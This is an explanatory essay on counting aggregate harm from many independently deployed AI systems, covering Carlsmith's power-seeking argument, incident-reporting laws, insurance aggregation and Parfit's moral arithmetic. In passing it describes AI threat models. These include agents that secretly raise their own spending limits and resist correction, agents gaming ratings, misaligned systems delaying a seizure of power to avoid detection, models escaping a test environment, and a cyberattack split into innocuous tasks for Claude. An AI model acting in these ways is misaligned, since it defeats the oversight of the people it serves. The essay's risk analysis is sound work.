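# Counting Collective Harm from Many Independently Deployed AI Systems

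## Why the harm of many AI systems is counted together

Collective harm from AI is the total damage from many AI systems that different people and organisations run. Even if each system does little damage, or rarely does any, the total can be very large because there are so many systems. Estimating the total requires choices that a study of one system can skip: where one system ends and another begins, which losses to add, whether failures happen separately or together, and how to treat losses that build up over years.

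Total harm matters in AI safety, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because one of the field's main arguments about catastrophe concerns the combined damage of many systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks that argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Two of the premises are about totals. The fourth concerns AI systems "collectively causing" more than $1 trillion of damage, and the fifth concerns power-seeking that grows "in aggregate" until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.

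### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith writes about existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from more power over it. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

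All six premises have a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith assigned each probability after the first on the assumption that every earlier premise is true. For each row, the last column below shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
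| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
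| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% beside premise 4 is the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find the safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith gave those three conditions together about a 21% chance, so his overall estimate for trillion-dollar damage by 2070 is roughly 14%.

He asked readers to treat the numbers as rough. His low and high estimates for the premises gave final results from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that people judging a later premise may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. The table shows his view as of April 2021, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

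### What premises 4 and 5 add up

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping power. In one of his examples, an AI that runs an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. This behaviour is misaligned and could be very harmful, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people's attempts to remove it from the grid. Premise 4 covers only damage from power-seeking, so the blackout in town B would not count toward the premise's trillion-dollar threshold.

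His case for 65% rests largely on the number and variety of people who could use APS systems. The less responsible ones would start early, and their competitors would feel pressure to follow. He was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. But earlier and smaller failures might have prompted an adequate response by then, or the systems might be too limited to do so much damage. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost trillions.

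For premise 5, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of the complete disempowerment of humanity. He still put the chance of disempowerment at 40%, because a world that had let failures cause that much damage would be in a dire position, and he was far from certain it would recover.

Neither premise requires one system to do all the damage. In Carlsmith's account, an owner who deploys a risky system collects the profit, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. The owner's decision also adds very little to the overall danger, since that particular system may be unlikely to misbehave, or able to do only limited harm if it does. But these small risks accumulate over time and across many owners. Carlsmith concludes that a catastrophe could come from the combined power-seeking of many "uncoordinated" systems, with no single system responsible, and cites one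 of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's failure stories as an example.

Carlsmith compares this problem to greenhouse gas emissions, which have a similar structure, but he notes a difference. Someone who emits carbon suffers almost none of the resulting harm, and only later, whereas someone who deploys a dangerous AI system could soon be harmed by it and so has a reason to be careful. He also points out that drug companies compete hard without an obvious collapse in safety standards, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability hold those standards up. Whether small AI risks accumulate therefore depends on facts about particular industries and cannot be determined from the structure of the incentives alone.

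The fifth premise also leaves open how many systems are involved. Humanity could lose power to one dominant AI or to many that compete with one another. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are powerless relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

Other philosophers doubt that AI systems would seek power to this extent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges an idea that supports premises 3 and 4, that power helps with almost any goal and so agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He examines a leading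 informal argument and a leading mathematical theorem and finds that neither establishes that agents would go this far.

Thorstad's objection counts more against premise 5 than premise 4, because many agents that each overstep a little could do a trillion dollars of damage without any aiming at world domination. But he also argues that systems become less likely to learn the wrong goal as they become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. If he is right, small oversteps would be rarer too, which would weaken premise 4 somewhat.

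### How large a trillion dollars is

Carlsmith gave the trillion dollars as an example of "high-impact", and the later version of the argument that Thorstad works from has no dollar figure. For scale, Carlsmith listed the costs of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion), the Chernobyl nuclear accident (about $770 billion), and Covid-19 in the United States (about $16 trillion).

These figures are themselves totals, and what they include differs considerably. The economists Cutler and Summers calculate the Covid-19 figure in *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* by adding $7.6 trillion of lost economic output up to 2030, $4.4 trillion for 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness and $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression. Slightly more than half of the total is the monetary value assigned to death, illness and distress.

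An estimate of about $700 billion for the Chernobyl explosion rests on much thinner evidence, and it reaches that size only by adding costs across three countries and thirty years. Samet and Seo (2016), in *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster*, reviewed 20 reports and found no cumulative estimate in any of them. They started with a Belarusian government figure of $235 billion for thirty years. A Ukrainian figure, extended to the same period, came to about $240 billion. They then tripled the Belarusian figure to cover Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, because each had about a third of the ten million people exposed. They described the result as uncertain.

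NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, estimates that Katrina cost $200 billion after adjustment for inflation, which is higher than Carlsmith's figure, and ranks it as the costliest hurricane in US records. Together, though, US weather disasters passed a trillion dollars long ago. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists 453 events between 1980 and September 2026 with a combined cost of more than $3.2 trillion, or about $7 billion each on average. Climate Central, a research organisation that took over the list from NOAA, leaves out deaths and health care, so its total is not directly comparable with the Covid-19 figure. The list also excludes disasters that cost less than $1 billion, however many there are.

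### Terms and a running example

A base model is a trained AI model on which companies build many products and agents. An instance is one running copy of a model. A deployment is one owner's use of an AI system for a purpose in the world, and it may involve many instances: a shop that runs fifty copies of a customer-service bot on a busy afternoon has fifty instances and one deployment. Thousands of other shops may have deployments on the same base model. (Carlsmith uses "deployment" a little differently, for the point at which a system leaves testing and gains real influence.)

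Expected loss is the average loss, which one finds by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. If the possible losses are L₁, L₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how real AI agents behave. Suppose that 200,000 companies each run one purchasing agent, an AI system that chooses suppliers, places orders and pays for them. Each year, each agent has a 1% chance of acting against its owner's intent, at a cost of $5 million.

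One company's expected loss is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year. If the agent saves the company more than that, running it is profitable on average even if the company bears the whole loss. If others bear part of the loss, smaller savings are enough. Carlsmith's individual owner is in this position, and the decision to run the agent looks reasonable from inside the firm.

Across all the companies, an average of 2,000 agents go wrong each year, so the expected loss is 2,000 times $5 million, or $10 billion a year. If every agent failed at once, the loss would be 200,000 times $5 million, or $1 trillion, which is a hundred times the expected yearly loss. These figures are not enough to calculate how likely that is, because it depends on whether the agents have a shared cause of failure, meaning one fault, input or event that makes many of them fail, such as a flaw in a common base model.

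Anyone who wants to count collective harm, in this example or in the world, has to answer these questions:

1. What is one system, and what is one incident? The example could contain 200,000 systems or, if all the companies use the same base model, arguably one. And if each $5 million loss is a separate incident, a register with Climate Central's billion-dollar minimum would contain none of them.
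2. Which harms belong in the sum? Premise 4 takes in only misaligned power-seeking, and an agent that simply orders the wrong goods is not obviously doing that. Deaths and distress need a price, or a column of their own.
3. How often does a deployment do harm? The example stipulates 1% a year, whereas a real count needs evidence for its rate.
4. How does a shared cause change the total, and in particular the chance of a loss far above the average?
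5. How often do different AI systems in fact fail in the same way?
6. When many agents do the same harmful thing, are they adjusting to one another in pursuit of a joint result, or did they merely respond alike?
7. How should losses from different years add up? At $10 billion a year the example takes a century to reach $1 trillion, and few people would notice a particular year in which something went badly wrong.
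8. Should a limit apply to each system or to the total? A rule that tolerates an expected loss of $50,000 from one agent tolerates all 200,000 of them, unless someone also sets a limit on the sum.

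## Deciding what counts as one system and one incident

Anyone measuring collective harm has to decide what counts as one system and what counts as one incident. These choices affect how many failures are counted, how large each one looks and whether it crosses a legal threshold, but they don't change the total loss.

### Four ways to count the same failures

Suppose that 200 of the 200,000 purchasing agents in the running example fail in one year because of the same flaw, losing $5 million each and $1 billion in total. Suppose also, for this illustration only, that each failure involves two instances, one that chooses the supplier and one that pays. One developer built all the agents on two of its base models. The newer model is involved in 120 of the failures and the older one in 80.

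| Unit | Number that failed | Loss per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 400 | $2.5 million |
| Deployment | 200 | $5 million |
| Base model | 2 | $600 million and $400 million |
| Developer | 1 | $1 billion |

The failure rate also depends on the unit. It is 0.1% if we count deployments and 100% if we count base models, since both models failed. A company thinking of buying an agent would want the rate per deployment, while an engineer looking for the flaw would want to know that both models have it.

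Deciding what counts as one system does not settle what counts as one incident. If the 200 agents had failed for 200 unrelated reasons, it would be odd to call that one incident just because they had the same developer. One cause can also affect systems from many developers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, which planted disinformation where AI developers would pick it up as training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. Counting each product separately would make this ten incidents, but grouping them by cause would make it one.

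### What the laws count as one incident

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", and its definition includes both a minimum amount of harm and the phrase "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of these things:

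- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table compares this definition with five others.

| Definition | Harm required | How it describes the unit | Status in December 2026 |
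|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "a single incident involving a frontier model" | In force |
| California's SB 1047, "critical harm" | For most categories, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Includes a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act as first signed, "critical harm" | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Harm from a developer's creation, use, storage or release of a frontier model | Replaced before it took effect |
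| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Enacted, with most rules for high-risk systems postponed |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | "an event, circumstance or series of events" involving "one or more AI systems" | Not a law |

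SB 53 does not define "single incident". In the running example, an agent that only orders the wrong goods would not meet the conduct test. But suppose the 200 agents had obtained money by false pretences, which SB 53 treats as a form of theft. Each fraud would fall far below the threshold if counted as a separate incident. Even if all the frauds were counted as one incident, the loss would be exactly $1 billion, and the law requires more than $1 billion.

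Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A loss of control that injures even one person qualifies, so sixty such accidents with one death each would produce sixty reports, and an official could notice the pattern. Financial losses trigger a report only as part of a single incident that exceeds $1 billion, so losses from many smaller incidents would not accumulate in the office's files.

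California's legislators changed the thresholds several times. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the final bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An earlier draft of SB 53 that the committee analysed set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, so the final law is stricter on this point. Legislators also agreed not to count a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, as property damage.

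New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The definition of critical harm in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a summary for companies, doesn't mention a "single incident". It ties the harm to what the developer did with its model, so a court might have been able to add up losses from many events. The 200 frauds would then have just met the threshold, which was "at least" $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this definition with California's, which includes the words "a single incident". Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting for frontier AI, according to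 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European guidelines and their critics

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one death is enough to make an incident serious. Harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This property test suits a wrecked machine better than $5 million spent on the wrong goods, and an AI purchasing agent might not be a high-risk system anyway.

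The Act does have one rule for grouping breaches. A "widespread infringement" can be a set of breaches with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, that one operator commits at the same time in at least three EU countries. If a serious incident is also a widespread infringement, the reporting deadline falls from 15 days to two. But under the Commission's draft, a widespread infringement has to be reported under Article 73 only if it already qualifies as a serious incident, so small breaches do not become reportable by being widespread. The breaches must also share one operator. If each company is the operator of its own purchasing agent, 200 failures at 200 companies would not fit this definition.

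Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026) for assuming that an incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. They wanted the Commission to recognise harm that comes from systems interacting and harm that accumulates over many occurrences. One of their examples is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into innocuous-looking tasks and gave them to its model Claude one at a time. They argue that no single task would clearly have been reportable.

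They are on firm ground about the single system. The Act refers to "an AI system", and the Commission's test of causation in the draft is whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction. This test works badly when many systems contribute. In the Flash Crash of 2010, another of their examples, automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Removing any one of those systems might have made little difference, so each could pass the test as harmless. (New York's law would leave out most of this loss for another reason, since falls in the value of equity do not count.)

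Their complaint about single occurrences is only partly right. The Commission's examples of reportable breaches of fundamental rights include a hiring system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. Each example is a pattern across many decisions, and the Commission would require reports only for significant breaches "on a large scale". So under the draft, repeated decisions by one system can together count as one incident, at least for breaches of rights. The draft also includes the OECD's broader definition, which covers a series of events and several systems, but only in a footnote.

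The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the criticism still has no official answer. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the Act's Chapter III obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

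Fernández Ashman and colleagues also objected that outsiders had no structured way to report incidents. This has partly changed. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two tools from the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Any person or organisation can file a complaint about an AI system under the office's authority, though not anonymously. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Someone at the office would still have to notice that complaints about different systems had the same cause.

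Connecting failures that share a cause will be easier for some products than for others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports about them. If other companies build high-risk products on that model, they report to the national authorities where each incident occurred. Reports of two hundred failures with one cause could then be split among authorities in many countries.

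The Act also has a reporting duty based on the model. Under Article 55, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to one reason. The duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released. Whether the duty applied could therefore depend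 on which model one treats as the system that failed.

### Grouping small incidents by root cause

Gomez and colleagues designed a framework that does combine small incidents. It is meant to help officials decide whether an AI incident needs an international response, and assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
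3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a developer's loss of control? If so, assessors escalate it immediately, even if no harm has occurred.
4. Does it have the same root cause as earlier incidents within a set period? If so, assessors treat them all as one cluster.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
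6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

At the end, assessors escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. Because they form clusters before judging severity, they can assess the combined harm. A $5 million loss from one purchasing agent would probably stop at criterion 5, whereas assessors would consider a cluster of 200 such losses under that criterion as a $1 billion loss.

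Gomez and colleagues took the idea of clustering from DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience in finance that requires firms to add together related IT incidents with the same root cause. DORA also uses several modest thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and a cost of €100,000. The researchers found no comparable rule in SB 53. They note that the EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads "at scale across the value chain", but it provides no method for detecting such patterns.

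They tried the framework on ten cases, most of them documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. In one of the escalated cases, thousands of users acting independently used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The researchers thought a single image might rate level 2 or 3, and the millions together level 4 or 5.

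But when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, which makes that higher rating less secure. Neither did a case about psychological harm to chatbot users, which they had also marked for escalation. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining categories, so the assessors must have relied partly on their own judgement. Grouping events by cause determines which ones belong together, but adding different kinds of harm requires a further rule.

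Clusters can also overlap. Entry 968 in the AI Incident Database, a public register, appears in two of the ten cases, one about Russian influence campaigns and one about the Pravda network. The overlap doesn't matter when the purpose is to raise an alarm, but anyone adding up the two clusters' losses would count that entry twice.

Someone also has to discover the shared cause, and no developer can see the failures of its competitors' products. Sharing data between companies would help, but it would not have been enough to expose the Russian campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases cannot represent every type of risk, and that other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently.

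### How insurers group losses

Insurers have long had to decide what counts as one loss, because the answer determines how much they pay. A liability policy usually has a deductible, which the customer pays first, and a limit on what the insurer pays, and both often apply to each loss. An aggregation clause sets out when several claims count as one loss, and its wording matters a great deal. Some clauses group claims that arise from one "event", and others group those that arise from one "originating cause".

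The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered the difference in *Axa Reinsurance v Field* in 1996, a case that followed claims of negligent underwriting at Lloyd's of London. The original liability policies grouped claims by originating cause, while the reinsurance, which covered the insurers, grouped losses by event. The court rejected the argument that the two phrases had the same effect. An event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, whereas a cause can be much broader, such as a continuing state of affairs or something that failed to happen.

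Suppose the developer of the purchasing agents has liability insurance and 200 customers each claim $5 million. A flaw in the model would probably count as one originating cause, but the 200 bad purchases, made on different days in different companies, would be harder to describe as one event. Suppose also that the policy has a $1 million deductible and a $100 million limit, each applying per loss. The insurer would pay $4 million on each of 200 separate losses, or $800 million in total, but only $100 million if the claims formed one loss. With a $10 million deductible, the insurer would instead pay nothing on the separate losses and $100 million on the combined one. Grouping claims broadly can therefore favor either side, and both have to negotiate the wording without knowing which kind of loss will occur.

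This kind of aggregation clause groups claims within one policy. It gives an insurer little protection if the same flaw harms 200 customers with separate policies, because each can claim up to their own limit. Insurers usually rely on customers having bad years at different times, and a flaw in a widely used base model could undermine that. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were looking to exclude AI liabilities arising from systemic risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion removes the insurer's exposure to a shared failure but leaves the loss with the companies that use the AI or the people it harms.

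### A procedure for counting

Because different groupings are useful for different purposes, an analyst should record the choice and show how much depends on it:

1. List every loss once, with its date, deployment, base model and developer, and its cause if anyone has established it.
2. Write down the grouping rule before adding anything up, including how far apart in time two losses may be.
3. Group losses that have a shared cause. Choose the most specific fault, input or event without which none of them would have happened. Without this restriction, a cause as broad as "competition between AI companies" could turn almost everything into one incident.
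4. Leave a loss on its own if its cause is unknown, and state how many such losses there are.
5. Put each loss in only one group, and check that the total is the same under every grouping.
6. Report the number of incidents and the largest one under at least two groupings.

Suppose exactly 2,000 purchasing agents go wrong in one year, the average in the running example. Investigators trace 200 of the failures to one flaw and find no shared cause for the other 1,800.

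| Grouping | Incidents | Largest incident | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By deployment | 2,000 | $5 million | $10 billion |
| By shared cause | 1,801 | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The count by shared cause can change as investigators learn more. If they traced another 50 failures to the same flaw, the count would fall to 1,751 incidents and the total would still be $10 billion, but the largest incident would grow to $1.25 billion. That is above California's threshold if the 250 failures count as one incident.

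## Deciding which harms belong in the sum

The $10 billion a year in the running example is what the companies themselves lose, with no gains subtracted. An analyst could report a bigger loss, a smaller one or even a gain from the same 2,000 failures, depending on what the sum includes.

### Benefits, baselines and transfers

The table below applies five rules separately to the same year, using four more invented figures. Each agent saves its owner $60,000 a year, before counting any failures. Human buyers doing the same work would have lost $4 billion through mistakes. In 400 of the failures, the agent paid a fraudster. Insurers reimbursed the companies for $3 billion of their losses.

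| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the companies' losses | 2,000 × $5 million | $10 billion loss |
| Subtract the benefits | $10 billion − (200,000 × $60,000) | $2 billion gain |
| Subtract what human buyers would have lost | $10 billion − $4 billion | $6 billion loss |
| Leave out money that went to fraudsters | $10 billion − (400 × $5 million) | $8 billion loss |
| Add the insurers' payments | $10 billion + $3 billion | $13 billion loss |

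The net figure helps someone decide whether purchasing agents are worth having. It is a poor measure of danger, because savings at 198,000 companies don't help the 2,000 that lost $5 million, and rising savings could hide a rising number of failures. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold is for damage, without subtracting benefits.

Comparing the agents with human buyers shows how much harm AI has added, but it requires estimating what the human buyers would have done. The comparison also has to remove all the AI systems at once. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter individually made the victim worse off, but together they did. Parfit proposed that the group responsible for a harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting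 differently.

Suppose two agents at different companies leak the same supplier's secret price list, and either leak alone would have cost the supplier $5 million. The loss remains if we remove only one agent, so an analyst who tests the agents separately finds no harm, even though removing both would prevent the loss. The analyst can also overcount. If the loss had required errors by both agents, removing either one would have prevented it, and adding the two results would give $10 million for a $5 million loss.

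Parfit's rule sometimes produces a tie. Five agents might overload a website that any four of them would have overloaded. Removing any two would have kept the site running, so no particular pair is responsible. The analyst can still count the loss once without deciding which agents to blame. Doubling the number of agents also doesn't necessarily double the harm. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit pointed out that each additional act may have less effect than the one before, and none beyond some threshold.

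A count of misaligned power-seeking should include theft, even though economists usually leave it out when they measure society's total loss. They treat theft as a transfer. When an agent pays $5 million to a fraudster, the company is poorer and the fraudster is richer, so society as a whole has lost much less than $5 million. But an AI system that steals $5 million can spend it, and Carlsmith lists getting access to money among his examples of seeking power.

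The last row of the table is an error because the insurers' $3 billion is part of the companies' $10 billion. The insurers' payments only changed who bore that part of the loss. Adding the fall in the companies' share prices would also count some losses twice, since the fall partly reflects the same losses. An analyst can avoid double counting by counting each dollar of loss only for whoever finally bears it.

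### Converting deaths into money

Government economists use the value of a statistical life to add deaths to financial losses. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases the method on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also has rules for giving comparable values to injuries.

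The dollar value assigned to each death makes a large difference to the total. Cutler and Summers used $7 million in their Covid-19 estimate. The department's value for 2020 was $11.6 million, which would have raised the estimate from $16 trillion to about $19 trillion. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars equals about 85,000 deaths at the department's value for that year. The two limits in California's law, 50 deaths and $1 billion of property damage, would be equal if each death were valued at $20 million.

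A total in dollars conceals several things about the deaths in it:

- Whether there were any. A trillion dollars could be 70,000 deaths and no damaged property, or the reverse.
- Who died. Under guidance from April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It went back to a single value on 24 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). For an analyst following the commission, the cost of a child's death halved that day.
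- Why the total changed. The Department of Transportation's value rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, because of inflation and higher real incomes. A graph of AI damage in dollars could therefore go up while the number of deaths stayed the same.
- Whether the deaths came together. The value comes from small risks to many people, and it gives 70,000 deaths scattered across a country the same cost as the deaths of everyone in one town.

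Healthy years of life lost are another possible unit. A count of deaths treats a death at 30 and a death at 75 alike, but if both people would have stayed healthy until 80, the first loses fifty healthy years and the second loses five.

Loss of control is even harder to convert into dollars. An agent that copies itself to a server outside its owner's reach may have damaged nothing, in which case it adds nothing to the total. Such an event has no market price, and inventing one would make the total look more precise than it is. It is better to record these events separately, noting what the system gained and whether people regained control.

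### Sorting failures by cause

A correct total can still include harms that are irrelevant to a particular argument. Premise 4, for example, concerns only misaligned power-seeking by APS systems, which excludes most of the ways AI can cause losses.

Carlsmith describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but picks a stock that falls. Its designers did not intend the loss, but its behaviour was not misaligned, because it had the right objective and made a bad prediction. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He also leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, since those people, not the AI, are seeking it.

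The next table sorts the 2,000 failures in the running example by cause. The numbers are again invented.

| Cause | Example | Failures | Loss | Counts toward premise 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent misreads a specification and orders the wrong parts | 1,500 | $7.5 billion | No |
| Human misuse | A fraudster tricks the agent into paying a fake supplier | 400 | $2 billion | No |
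| Misaligned, but not power-seeking | The agent favours suppliers that give it good ratings, because its training rewarded ratings | 80 | $0.4 billion | No |
| Misaligned power-seeking | The agent secretly raises its own spending limit and resists correction | 20 | $0.1 billion | Yes, if the agent is an APS system |

If only losses from power-seeking counted, the sum would include just 1% of the total. At a constant yearly rate, all losses together would reach $1 trillion in a century, while losses from power-seeking alone would take 10,000 years. Separating power-seeking from ordinary errors is also different from grouping failures by shared cause, since the 200 failures that investigators traced to one flaw could all be ordinary errors.

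The boundaries between these rows are uncertain. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from something else. If investigators discovered that the 80 agents in the third row had been collecting good ratings to win bigger budgets, the amount that counts toward premise 4 would rise fivefold, to $500 million, but the total would still be $10 billion.

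The other $9.5 billion or more in losses is weak evidence about the premise. It might show that owners deploy agents carelessly, which would make the premise somewhat more likely. But large losses from ordinary errors could also lead to recalls, new laws and better safety standards, and Carlsmith expects responses like these to prevent some later failures. The small number in the last row is weak evidence too. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment, because seizing power too early would risk detection. A low count of power-seeking incidents could therefore mean that few systems seek power, or that some are waiting to do so.

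### Two ways to lose a trillion dollars

A loss of $125 to each of the world's 8 billion people adds up to $1 trillion, and the destruction of a large city could cost the same. In the table, the imaginary city has a million residents, and each death costs $14.2 million.

| | $125 from everyone | A destroyed city |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| People harmed | 8 billion | 1 million |
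| Deaths | None | 20,000, or $284 billion |
| Other losses | $1 trillion | $716 billion |
| Largest loss to one person | $125 | Their life |

For some of the poorest people, $125 is weeks of income, and losing it could be disastrous. To keep the moral question clear, this comparison assumes that it is a minor loss for everyone. Most people would then think the destroyed city much worse. Philosophers disagree about whether enough minor losses could ever be as bad, which affects what a total means.

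### Small contributions to severe harm

Parfit's best-known case on this subject has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these people the Harmless Torturers and argues that each of them acts just as wrongly as under the old method.

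If 1,000 AI systems each took 12.5 cents from every person on Earth, each system would take $1 billion and everyone would lose $125. An analyst who ignored each loss of less than a dollar would find no harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same issue about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which may have harmed many people too slightly for them to notice. She agreed with Parfit that acts with such effects can matter morally.

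One objection is that an effect nobody can feel is not a harm. Parfit tests this with a torturer who comes to work alone on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, with the same imperceptible effect as on any other day. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the tiny effects of a single act cannot explain why the Harmless Torturers' acts are wrong, and we have to appeal to what the group does together.

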